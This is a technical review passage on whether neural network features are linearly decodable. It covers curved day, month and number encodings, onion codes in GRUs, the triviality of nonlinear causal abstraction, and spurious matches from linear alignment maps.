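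The best description also changed with the task, so a target that suits one task may be wrong for another, even with the same inputs. When the same kind of network learned to reverse its input, position from the end rose to 99% and position from the start fell to 6%. When it learned to sort the digits, counts reached 89%, close to the 92% of the best description. None of the six descriptions fitted a version of the network that read and wrote in both directions. McCoy and colleagues offered several possible reasons, including that the network used a description they had not considered.

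## Which other reported nonlinear encodings survive a change of target?

Onion representations are one of several proposed counterexamples to the strong form of the LRH. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a review of interpretability, cites six papers as evidence that linear directions don't describe every representation well. One is the onion paper, and at least three of the others study how language models represent days and months. Other researchers have proposed counterexamples involving numbers, positions in a line of text, and the memories of recurrent networks.

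For each reported encoding, we ask which change of target would make it linear and whether the new target is natural by the criteria above. Most of these encodings are curved, meaning that the hidden states for successive values lie along a circle or some other curve instead of a straight line. But a linear probe can usually decode them, often without any change of target.

### Days and months on a circle

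Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known case in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. They grouped the vectors learned for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by similarity and looked at what each cluster contributed to the hidden states. In one cluster, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Two other clusters gave circles for the months and for the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

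The researchers tested whether models use such circles by asking them questions like "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has such circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the hidden state at the word for the day to the cosine and sine of that day's angle on a circle. They used this map to move the state to another day's point, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state at that word.

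The map they fitted is a linear probe, and its two outputs are enough to identify the day, just as a linear probe could read the 30 tokens spaced around a circle in an earlier example. The margin is wider with seven days than with 30 tokens, since the stored day scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.62. With twelve months, the neighbours score 0.87. The probe can therefore read the day or month without any change of target.

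Changing the vector's length multiplies the probe's scores for all the days by the same number, so the probe still picks the same day. Mistral 7B also seems to use the angle to determine the day. When Engels and colleagues moved the model's hidden state to points inside and outside the circle, its answers were consistent with this. In an onion representation, by contrast, shortening a token's vector changes the sequence position it encodes.

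A linear probe can read the day without relying on the circular shape. If each value of a variable has its own point, the probe can pick the value whose point is nearest, using the same scores that identified the whole input in the previous section. This works whatever curve the points lie on, although noise or other stored facts may make neighbouring points hard to tell apart. The second token in an onion representation, however, has no single point, because the state also depends on the first token.

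A circle is a nonlinear encoding if the target is the day as a number from 1 to 7, because Sunday and Monday are adjacent on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. On an exact circle, the best weighted sum of cosine and sine explains only 66% of the variance in that number (63% for months). Replacing the number with the cosine and sine of the day's angle, or with the day's name, removes the problem. Both are natural targets, since days repeat in a cycle and anyone can define either target without looking at the network.

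### What the irreducibility test measures

Engels and colleagues also asked whether a circle was two separate one-dimensional features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. A feature is also reducible if it is a mixture of parts that never occur together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog. On a circle, knowing the cosine narrows the sine down to two values, so the coordinates are not independent under any rotation.

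Real hidden states meet such conditions only approximately, so the researchers measured how close each cluster came. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates under any rotation. It was 0.95 bits for the days cluster, where 0 would mean independence. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band around some line, which was 47.5% for the same cluster. On a score that combined the two, the clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

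Irreducibility and linear decodability are different properties. A linear probe can decode the circle even though it is irreducible. The one-number onion code cannot be split further because it has only one dimension, but no linear probe can decode its second token.

Engels and colleagues accept this distinction in a footnote. They explain that their features are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Their evidence therefore counts against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not against the claim that linear probes can read every feature.

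The circle may not even be a single feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a layer could also produce a circle by compressing several correlated one-dimensional features. The days could be seven such features, with neighbouring days more alike than distant ones. A linear probe could read the day in either case.

### Numbers on a helix

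Numbers have a similar structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the hidden state for a number a as

h = C·B(a),

where C is a fitted matrix and B(a) is a list containing a itself and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line.

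To test the formula, they gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's hidden state with the helix for the original number, and measured how much the score for the original answer rose. The helix raised it by 7.21 units, compared with 8.34 for the full original hidden state. Keeping only the nine directions in which the hidden states vary most, to match the nine entries in B(a), raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than those nine directions on three of five other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, so models may use structure in these tasks that the formula omits.

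The formula for the helix is a linear map from B(a) to the hidden state. It assigns mostly perpendicular directions to the periodic terms, so a linear probe can reverse the map. A probe can also read the number a without a change of target, because a is itself an entry in B(a). Kantamneni and Tegmark nonetheless count the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis.

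The helix's other entries make further targets linearly decodable. The cosine with period 2 is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so a linear probe can tell them apart. A linear probe could not do this if the hidden states lay on a straight number line, because even and odd numbers would alternate along it, like the correct answers for the third token in the one-number code, and no single threshold would separate them.

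Later work suggests that a ribbon is usually a better description than the helix. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared several shapes in 1,457 fits to hidden states from arithmetic problems. A ribbon had the most support in 1,208 of them, a torus in 230, and a plain helix in two. All 338 strongly supported winners were ribbons or tori. The ribbon formula adds products of the helix's linear and circular terms to the helix formula, so the circle can change as the number grows. These products are additional entries in B(a), and a linear probe can still read the number if they have their own directions.

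### A curved count of characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters it has seen since the last line break. After the first layer, a linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance in this count. But the average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions.

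A single weighted sum ignores the curve but loses little accuracy. If the counts are spread evenly along the lines in the researchers' dataset, 98.5% corresponds to a typical error of about four characters. A probe with a separate score for each of the 150 counts had a typical error of five.

The curve may be more useful for picking out a range of counts. If the counts lie on a straight line, a single threshold cannot separate those between 35 and 55 from the rest, but if they lie on a curve, it can separate a bend containing them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension would not be expressive enough and 150 would be wasteful, and that a rippled curve in a few dimensions is the best compromise. They also showed that the model uses this code by changing the count within the six-dimensional subspace, which was enough to change where the model broke the line.

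Linear probes are also accurate for other ordered quantities that models represent in several dimensions. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes were highly accurate for every quantity tested in three models, although the size of a number took up four or five dimensions.

### Codes that need a different target

Some encodings look nonlinear until the researcher changes the target. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), by Levy and Geva, proposes that models store the digits of a number rather than its value. A model that stored only digits could represent 47 as a 4 on one circle and a 7 on another. A linear probe could then read each digit, just as it reads the day of the week.

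A linear probe for the number's value would do much worse, because the best weighted sum of the four circle coordinates explains only 63% of the variance in the numbers from 0 to 99. A researcher who tried only this target might report a nonlinear encoding. Digits meet the criteria for a natural target better than adjacent pairs of tokens do, because every combination of digits is possible and we can change one digit without changing another. This change of target may be unnecessary for real models. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the causal evidence for Levy and Geva's circles as limited, and their own formula includes the number's value alongside a circle for its last digit.

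Gurnee and colleagues similarly made little progress with their first probes. They later concluded that they had been looking for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a combination of the current position and the line width.

The clearest recent case is *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a paper on the review's list of counterexamples. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what month is six months after August. Using distributed alignment search, they found that the model combines the two inputs at layer 18, at the last token of the question. If the model did this by moving around a circle of months, a linear map onto that circle should have recovered the answer there. The map did not reliably recover a circle until layers 22 to 25, although swapping values in an eight-dimensional subspace could already change the answer just after layer 18.

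The model had stored a different variable, the ordinary sum. It first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February in later layers. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums to recover cosines and sines with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the same probes recovered them at layer 18 in the questions about months.

They also copied part of the hidden state from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. Over 60% of the time, the model then output the predicted sum or that sum plus 100. It never output a month. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although the answer to both is September. So at this layer the model still distinguishes sums that give the same month.

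Changing the target from "September" to "21" is much like changing it from "black" to "mine". Anyone can compute the sum from the question, and the model uses it. Editing the circles for the sum shifted the model's answers to the predicted months, though the edited circles had to be ten times larger than normal. This case is therefore closer to the Othello case than to the onion case.

Feucht and colleagues also found the circles that Engels and colleagues reported. The circles appear at the word for the starting month or day, but the addition happens at a later token and uses different features. The circles may therefore store the input without being the mechanism that calculates the answer. The two groups studied different models, so this may not be true of Mistral 7B.

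### Straight edits of curved codes

Curvature matters more for editing hidden states than for reading them. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about days, months, letters and ages. They averaged the hidden states for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the hidden state from one answer to another in 50 steps, along the curve or in a straight line.

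Along the curve, the model's output passed through the answers in order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between answers that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single answer. The difference between two outputs also correlated more strongly with distance along the curve than with straight-line distance (0.999 versus 0.36 for ages).

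When the days of the week lie on a circle, editing the state along a straight line can fail even if a linear probe reads every day correctly. Halfway along the line from Tuesday to Friday, the state is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. The probe's scores for the seven days are then less than a quarter as far apart as on the circle, so small disturbances can change which day scores highest. These experiments count against the assumption that adding a fixed vector always produces a sensible intermediate state, but they do not show that linear probes fail.

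Barez and colleagues also list *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, by Tiblias and others (2026), which is about the shapes that features form in language models. A curved shape alone would not make any of these features a counterexample like the onion encoding, because a linear probe can read a feature that lies on a curve.

### Recurrent networks that rotate old inputs

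Encodings of several variables in few dimensions are better candidates for staying nonlinear under every natural choice of target. A recurrent network has to fit more and more inputs into a hidden state of fixed size, so inputs from different times overlap. Sharma and colleagues, who studied networks that recalled a series of items after a delay, call this overlap temporal superposition.

Suppose a network multiplies its hidden state by the same matrix W at each step, then adds the vector for the new input. An input with vector v contributes Wᵏv to the hidden state after k more steps. If W only shrinks vectors, the length of Wᵏv encodes the input's age, as in the toy onion model, and if W only rotates them, the direction does. W can also do both, as in the spiral that Momeni and colleagues fitted to their word-repeating network.

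The delayed-recall networks use rotation. Shi and colleagues describe a version with two numbers in its hidden state, where old states lie at angles of about 90 to 270 degrees and a ReLU (the max(0, ·) step) suppresses them. Shrinking alone cannot produce this arrangement, because it doesn't change a vector's angle. Old inputs may also shrink, but we can't determine that from the angles.

In a simple code of this kind, a two-number state rotates by 120 degrees at each step without shrinking, so inputs from the last three steps point in three evenly spaced directions. Projecting the state onto the newest input's direction gives 1 for that input and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU turns the negative values into 0. If at most one input is present, a linear probe with a threshold of 0.5 can also detect the newest input.

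If all three inputs are present, their vectors add up to zero, which gives the same state as no inputs. Adding decay would make these two states different, but two dimensions would still be too few for a linear probe to read all three inputs if they occur in every combination. Whether the encoding is linear therefore depends on how often inputs occur together.

It also matters whether the target is an input's presence or its amount. In an example from Shi and colleagues, one dimension holds the amounts of two features that are rarely active. A ReLU decoder can recover both amounts almost perfectly when the features are rare enough, but a linear decoder always leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. The dimension can store the difference between the two amounts, which a linear probe can read exactly. But the difference is a less natural target than the amounts themselves, because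 it combines two quantities that we can change separately. Unlike an onion representation, this code does not need peeling, because one ReLU per feature can recover both amounts at once.

*Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dobson and Ragni, 2026) gives a reason to expect inputs to overlap. A recurrent network can keep apart at most as many independent input directions as its hidden state has dimensions. In untrained networks with 200-dimensional hidden states, the effective number of directions stopped growing well below 200 over 100 steps, because inputs from different times became increasingly aligned.

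To avoid the overlap, Dobson and Ragni gave each time step its own block of eight numbers and moved every block along by one place at each step. This network could reproduce ten tokens after a gap of 250 steps, while two other designs of the same size failed. However, its hidden state has to grow with the length of the sequence. Dobson and Ragni did not test what linear probes could read, so their results explain the pressure towards codes like the onion but do not provide another example.

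### When the search finds nothing

A failed search for a linear representation may also mean that the model has no representation to find, linear or nonlinear. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists a 2025 study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B by Merullo and others, which found linear representations of relations between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital. For relations between words that rarely occur together, such as a company and its chief executive, the survey's entry is "representation not found".

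The models may not have learned who runs most companies. If so, no change of target could make the relation linear, but that would not make it a nonlinear encoding. It would become a candidate only if the models could name the executives or a nonlinear probe could recover them. The survey rightly separates this case from the onion, circular and spiral representations, because the studies of those representations each found and described a structure.

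### The cases compared

In this table, "linear" means that a linear probe can read the target, whatever the shape of the code.

| Case | Target that a linear probe can read | Change of target | Is the new target natural? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days and months | Name of the day or month | None | – | Curved but linear |
| Numbers on a helix or ribbon | Value, last digit, odd or even | None | – | Curved but linear |
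| Characters in a line | Count | None | – | Curved but linear |
| Pure digit code | Each digit | From value to digits | Yes | Linear after a change of target |
| Calendar sums at layer 18 | Sum before conversion to a month | From month to sum | Yes | Linear after a change of target |
| Othello board | "Mine" or "yours" | From absolute to relative colour | Yes | Linear after a change of target |
| Inputs stored across time in two dimensions | Presence, if inputs rarely coincide | None that works for all combinations of three or more inputs | – | Depends on the data; a ReLU can read rare inputs |
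| Toy onion model | First token | From tokens to each token's set of positions | Disputed | Later tokens readable in sequence |
| Smallest onion GRUs | Probably the first token | None found so far | – | Later tokens readable mainly in sequence |
| Companies and chief executives | None found | None found | – | No representation found |

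## How can a researcher tell a real nonlinear encoding from one the analysis created?

A researcher who uses only linear tools can miss a nonlinear encoding. If Csordás and colleagues had stopped after their searches for linear subspaces, they could not have explained how their smallest GRUs stored a sequence. But a flexible enough tool can find an encoding in a network that does not have it.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* takes its title from a tradeoff between two risks. Researchers who allow only linear functions may overlook what a network does, but if they allow any function, they can match almost any network to any algorithm. There is no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes.

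### An older dispute about probes

Researchers had already met this problem with probes, since a powerful probe can learn to compute the target variable itself rather than reading it from the network. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise. In 2020 Pimentel and colleagues proposed measuring the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, but nobody settled how complex a probe may be.

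Interventions test whether the network uses the information, but they can have the same problem as probes. The researcher still has to find the right part of the hidden state to change, and the function that finds it can be as powerful as any probe.

### What an alignment map does

An algorithm here is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. To test whether a network implements the algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, an invertible function φ that turns a hidden state into the same number of new coordinates. The researcher also decides which coordinates hold which variable.

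The test is an interchange intervention on the new coordinates. The researcher copies one variable's coordinates from the source to the base, applies the inverse of φ, and lets the network finish running. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the output matches the algorithm's prediction. If the output matches in every case, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which is the formal way of saying that the network implements it.

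Distributed alignment search (DAS) restricts φ to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens without the restriction.

### Why any algorithm fits any network

The paper proves that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | Why it is plausible |
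|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | We could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ended | True of text and digital images |
| No lost inputs | Different inputs give different hidden states in every layer | Provable for transformers with random initial weights, ignoring rounding |
| Reachable outputs | In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output, without a tie | Can fail in theory for large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice |
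| Enough room | Each variable can have its own neuron, in a suitable order of layers, with a spare neuron in each layer | Modern networks are large |
| Task solved | The network gives the right output for every input | Researchers rarely analyse a network that fails at its task |

To see how the proof works, suppose a network decides whether two inputs are both 1, and we want to match it to an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the first input. We number the four possible input pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. If the hidden state consists of two numbers, the alignment map can turn the state for pair k into (k, k), so that each coordinate identifies the whole pair. We assign the first coordinate to the variable and leave the second unassigned.

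If input 2 is the base and input 3 is the source, copying the first coordinate from the source gives (3, 2). The algorithm predicts "yes", because the first input is now 1 and the second was already 1. No input produces the pair (3, 2), so we can choose which hidden state it corresponds to, and we pick one for which the network outputs "yes".

We can do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs. Each pair identifies the base and the source, so we can work out what the algorithm would output and pick a hidden state that leads to it. An invertible map can't use the same state twice, but there are infinitely many states. The result is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network supplies only some states that lead to "yes" and some that lead to "no".

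The full proof does this layer by layer. A single coordinate can identify a whole hidden state because the inputs are countable, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values. The spare neuron carries information about earlier variables to later layers.

The same construction works if the intermediate variable is whether the two inputs are equal. An algorithm that outputs "yes" when they are equal and the second one is 1 is also correct. The network would then implement both algorithms, so we would learn almost nothing about the network from finding that it implements either one.

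### Maps that researchers can train

The maps in the proof might be too strange for anyone to find in practice. To check, the researchers trained alignment maps made of reversible networks, whose layers can be undone exactly, and varied the networks' depth and width.

In one language task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's only variable is whether the giver is the person named first or second. The researchers tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With nonlinear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% on models of every size with random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still match the algorithm to them after training, although less accurately than with random weights.

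The theorem succeeds on these models even though it assumes that the network solves the task. That assumption matters when there is no swap, because the output is then the network's own. The accuracy score counts only cases with a swap, where the map determines the state from which the network continues.

The other main task was to decide whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched. Each object was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 neurons. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map reached over 80%. On the trained network, linear maps located the variables "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" well in early layers but much less well in the third. Nonlinear maps located them almost perfectly in all three layers, so the apparent difference between the layers disappeared.

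Some maps were still too hard to learn. When the algorithm's variable was the first object itself, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The reversible network's accuracy on its own training data did not exceed 55% with 1.28 million examples, but exceeded 99% with only 1,000. It could memorise the smaller set but could not learn the far more complicated function that the full set required.

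Training also changed how flexible a map had to be to match the algorithm. The largest Pythia model began to learn the mango task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible network matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Reversible networks with one or two layers matched it perfectly only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

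This pattern suggests that training puts the variable into a more accessible form. The researchers intuitively count this in favour of linear codes, but they say they cannot justify doing so formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even a linear map may perform part of the task's computation itself.

### Does the match hold for new inputs?

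A proof that a suitable map exists does not show that anyone can learn it from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* makes this point and describes the map in its own proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences, and the results did not separate the trained model from one with random weights. An additional experiment on the largest Pythia model used entirely different names for testing, which did separate them. Even complex maps failed on the random model, while on the trained model the nonlinear map still matched perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

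*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a more philosophical answer in its section "Triviality Revisited". It places the theorem in a line of arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of computation let physical systems implement computations trivially. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts, and the causal relations between them, must correspond to those of the computation. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough to rule out trivial implementations in neural networks if we allow any alignment map.

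Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep the permissive definition of implementation. An alignment map that passes the test gives control over the network, because it specifies how to change the hidden state to get the output the algorithm predicts. But they hold that a good explanation should also predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet, so not every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

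In their example, the task with two pairs of objects, a circuit could compute whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, without separately computing whether the second pair matches. Any two of these facts determine the third, just as whose turn it is and whether a piece is "mine" determine the piece's colour in Othello. A one-to-one change of variables therefore turns this circuit into one that checks each pair and compares the results. In the minimal sense, the first circuit implements the second circuit's algorithm, although many people would not want to explain its success that way.

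The difference between a real encoding and one the analysis created matters when the inputs change. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair for sameness, we can expect the child to be able to compare arrows pointing up and down too. The explanation supports this prediction only if the child uses the same internal variables for the new objects. Geiger and colleagues therefore want alignment maps to use variables "native to how the system works". They do not give a general rule for identifying these variables, and expect the right restrictions to differ between systems and tasks.

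They also say that the unnatural maps are hard to find, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This is true for the algorithm that copied the first object, but the same kind of network did learn maps for the mango task on models with random weights. The difficulty of training these maps is therefore a weak safeguard, and testing on new kinds of input is a better one.

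### Linear maps can also mislead

Restricting alignment maps to linear functions rules out the lookup table, but not every false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. A swap made through this map lets the property control the output, although the network never uses the property that way.

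Suppose a language model has a neuron g that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and that nothing later in the model uses. Another number, n, controls the verb, which is plural when n is above 0 and singular otherwise. For the singular subjects "man" and "woman", the states (g, n) are:

- man: (−1, −0.5)
- woman: (1, −0.5)

Both verbs are correctly singular. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, one of them measures g + n up to a constant factor. This sum is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman", so copying the rotated coordinate from "woman" to "man" raises the sum by 2, which adds 1 to both g and n. The new state is (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. The model has no rule that makes a verb plural when its subject is feminine, but the swap makes it look as if it does.

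Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever both directions exist and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. This holds even if the directions are perpendicular and the properties are unrelated. A second theorem, with stricter conditions, covers rotations.

They found such a map for gender and verb number in Pythia-1B. It consisted of a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. Rotations alone had some effect but were less reliable, partly because a rotation can't stretch a small difference into a large one.

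A false match is more likely to mislead researchers when the variable is plausible. In two-digit addition, a model might store whether the last digits add up to 10 or more, which requires carrying a 1. If it does, copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to locate this variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Searching with the slightly more flexible map turned up a carry variable that controlled the answer as predicted, and a researcher could easily have reported it as the model's own.

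Sutter and colleagues tested the map by moving hidden states to points all over its two-dimensional plane and recording the outputs. For a real feature, the subject's number (singular or plural), the original states already lay in the regions that produce the matching verb. For the carry, all the original states lay in a region where the output did not change. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction in which moving a state changed the output by 10.

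They also removed the plane from the model's hidden state. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The model therefore hardly needed the plane to add, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The earlier interventions showed that the plane could control the answer, but not that the model used it to carry.

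### A standard of evidence

Both flexible and linear tools can produce false matches, so a single high score should not convince anyone that a network has a nonlinear encoding. A stronger case combines several kinds of evidence, each of which guards against a different error. The last column applies them to the GRUs of size 64, the onion study's best case:

| Evidence | Error it guards against | Onion study |
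|---|---|---|
| Linear tools fail here but work on a comparable network | The search was too weak | Met |
| Other natural targets also fail | The researcher chose the wrong target | Met in part |
| A proof that no linear probe can work | The probe was badly trained | Not met, except in the toy model |
| A nonlinear form with few parameters, fixed in advance | The tool did the computation itself | Met in part |
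| Interventions change the output as predicted | The code is an unused by-product | Met |
| The method fails on untrained and mismatched networks | The method would succeed on anything | Met in part |
| A mechanism in the weights or gates | The form fits by coincidence | Met in part |

### Failure of linear tools

A failed linear search needs a positive control, which is a network where the same tools succeed. The size-64 GRUs that Csordás and colleagues trained without feedback are a good one. At size 48, the linear tools also did badly on the controls, so their failure on the networks with feedback is much less informative.

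The study also tried pairs of neighbouring tokens as a target. It did not try the set of positions where each token occurs, a target that makes the toy model's code linear. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the code is nonlinear for single tokens and pairs, but does not yet support it for every natural target.

### Proving that no linear probe can work

A trained probe can fail because of poor training or too little data. A geometric test avoids this problem. The convex hull of a group of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A linear probe can separate two finite groups of hidden states exactly when their convex hulls do not overlap.

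For the exclusive-or of the lamp and the door, the hulls overlap at (0.5, 1.5), which is the midpoint of the two "yes" states and also of the two "no" states.

In the toy onion model with γ = 0.4, the overlap shows up in a single equation:

B + 0.4A = 0.4 × (A + 0.4B) + 0.6 × (1.4B)

The hidden state for the sequence B, A equals a weighted average of the states for A, B and for B, B. Suppose a linear probe for the second token gets both A, B and B, B right, so that B scores higher than A in each. Because the probe is linear, the difference between its two scores for B, A is the same weighted average of the differences for the other two sequences. B must therefore also score higher for B, A, where the right answer is A.

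The equation holds for any γ between 0 and 1, with weights of γ and 1 − γ, in any number of dimensions and for any two different vectors A and B. With 30 possible tokens, no linear probe can be perfect if the groups for even two tokens overlap.

Researchers could run the same test on states from trained GRUs. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, would find either a probe that separates two groups of states or a set of weights that proves their hulls overlap. Anyone could check the weights by computing the sum. Csordás and colleagues report no such test, so the evidence for their trained networks is still that their probes did badly.

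The test needs many more states than the hidden state has dimensions. In 64 dimensions, a linear probe can split up to 65 states in general position in any way, so a test on a few dozen sequences would find no overlap even in a strongly nonlinear code. An overlap proves that no linear probe is perfect on those states, but a single stray state can create an overlap, so a probe could still be right nearly all the time. A researcher would also need to report error rates to show that a code is badly suited to linear reading.

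A proof of this kind also covers only one target. The counting argument for the one-number code covers a family of targets, but it requires the hidden state to be one-dimensional.

### A fixed form with few parameters

The lookup table in the triviality theorem works because the alignment map can treat every combination of base and source separately. A formula with few parameters can't do this, and the onion edit also doesn't depend on the other tokens in the sequence. With vectors of size 64, storing a separate vector for each of the 270 token-position pairs would take 17,280 numbers, compared with 2,176 for the onion formula.

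The onion edit is nevertheless a nonlinear intervention in the sense of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. An appendix by Csordás and colleagues shows that the edit is equivalent to a swap through a particular alignment map. That map decodes the tokens with the onion probe, replaces them with their learned vectors, and keeps the rest of the hidden state as a remainder. The inverse map scales the vectors appropriately and adds them to the remainder. The equivalence holds when the probe decodes the tokens correctly, which it did for about 97% of sequences at size 64.

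This part of the standard is only partly met because the researchers chose the formula after looking at the gates of the small networks. That is a normal way to form a hypothesis, and they tested it on sequences the networks had not seen, but they used the same kind of network to choose the formula and to test it. Momeni and colleagues later ran an independent test on LSTMs, which did not confirm the exponential part of the formula.

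The fitting data also appears to have included every token at every position. A test closer to the one with new names would leave out some combinations, such as token B at position 4, and check whether the formula predicts the edit. The prediction should succeed if the network combines one vector per token with one scale per position.

### Interventions and where the edited state ends up

The onion edit succeeds on the smallest networks, which is strong evidence that their decoders respond to magnitude as the formula predicts. That success would be hard to explain if the code were a by-product that the networks don't use.

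Parasite features suggest a further check. The researcher supplies the old and new tokens to the onion edit, so the edit tests how changing the state affects the output but not how the network distinguishes the two tokens. In principle, an edit could produce the right output sequence by putting the network in a state that no input produces.

A researcher could test for this by editing the GRU's state to change A, B, C to A, C, C, then measuring how far the edited state is from the one the GRU reaches when it reads A, C, C. If the two are close, the edit has reproduced the network's own code. Csordás and colleagues report only whether the output was right. Their onion probe is some evidence that the codes match, since it decodes natural states with a similar formula, but they do not say whether its token vectors agree with those used in the edit.

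### Untrained and mismatched networks

Csordás and colleagues report no results for untrained GRUs. An untrained GRU can't repeat a sequence, and adding a vector to its state is unlikely to change that, so the onion edit would almost certainly fail. But if the untrained network's gates stay near 0.5, each update roughly halves the scale of the older tokens, leaving the newest token largest. A probe that peels off tokens in reverse order might therefore be able to read the untrained network's state. Momeni and colleagues did include untrained networks in their LSTM study.

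The GRUs without feedback also serve as mismatched networks, because their code is mostly linear. At size 64, the onion edit passes this control because it works much less well on these GRUs, but the onion probe fails. In the largest networks, the edit fails too.

A researcher can also use a hypothesis known to be false as a control. Sutter and colleagues knew that gender does not determine verb number in English, so a successful match had to be spurious. For the GRUs, a researcher could shuffle the numbering of the positions before fitting the onion formula. If the onion encoding is real, the true order should fit much better than the shuffled ones. The control with a scale that changes in equal steps works the same way, but it tests only one alternative.

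### A mechanism in the gates

A description of how the network produces its code is the best protection against a coincidental fit, because it does not depend on the tool that found the code. The timing of the gates provides part of that description. They close at the same time at size 64 and at different times at size 1,024, as the two proposed codes would require.

The evidence so far is a visual match between plots of the gates and the proposed code. The GRU equations allow a more precise test. If the candidate state depends mainly on the current token, the gate values determine each token's weight in the final state. A researcher could compute these weights for every channel and compare them with the onion edit's learned scales, allowing for a constant factor per channel. The subtraction during writing needs a similar check, because the gates during reading do not show how the network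 removes a token after producing it. Csordás and colleagues have published their code, so others can retrain the networks and make both comparisons.

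## What does this change for the linear representation hypothesis and its tools?

The smallest GRUs store the token at every position and use it to produce their output, but none of the linear methods that researchers have tried can find most of those tokens. The linear representation hypothesis comes in several forms, and this result affects only the most sweeping one:

| Claim | Effect of the onion result |
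|---|---|
| Every feature in every network has a linear representation | False, if the features are tokens at positions and "linear" includes linear decoding |
| The vast majority of features do | None, because the claim allows exceptions |
| Some or many features do | None, and the larger GRUs are further examples |
| In practice, the features of large trained language models do | Open |

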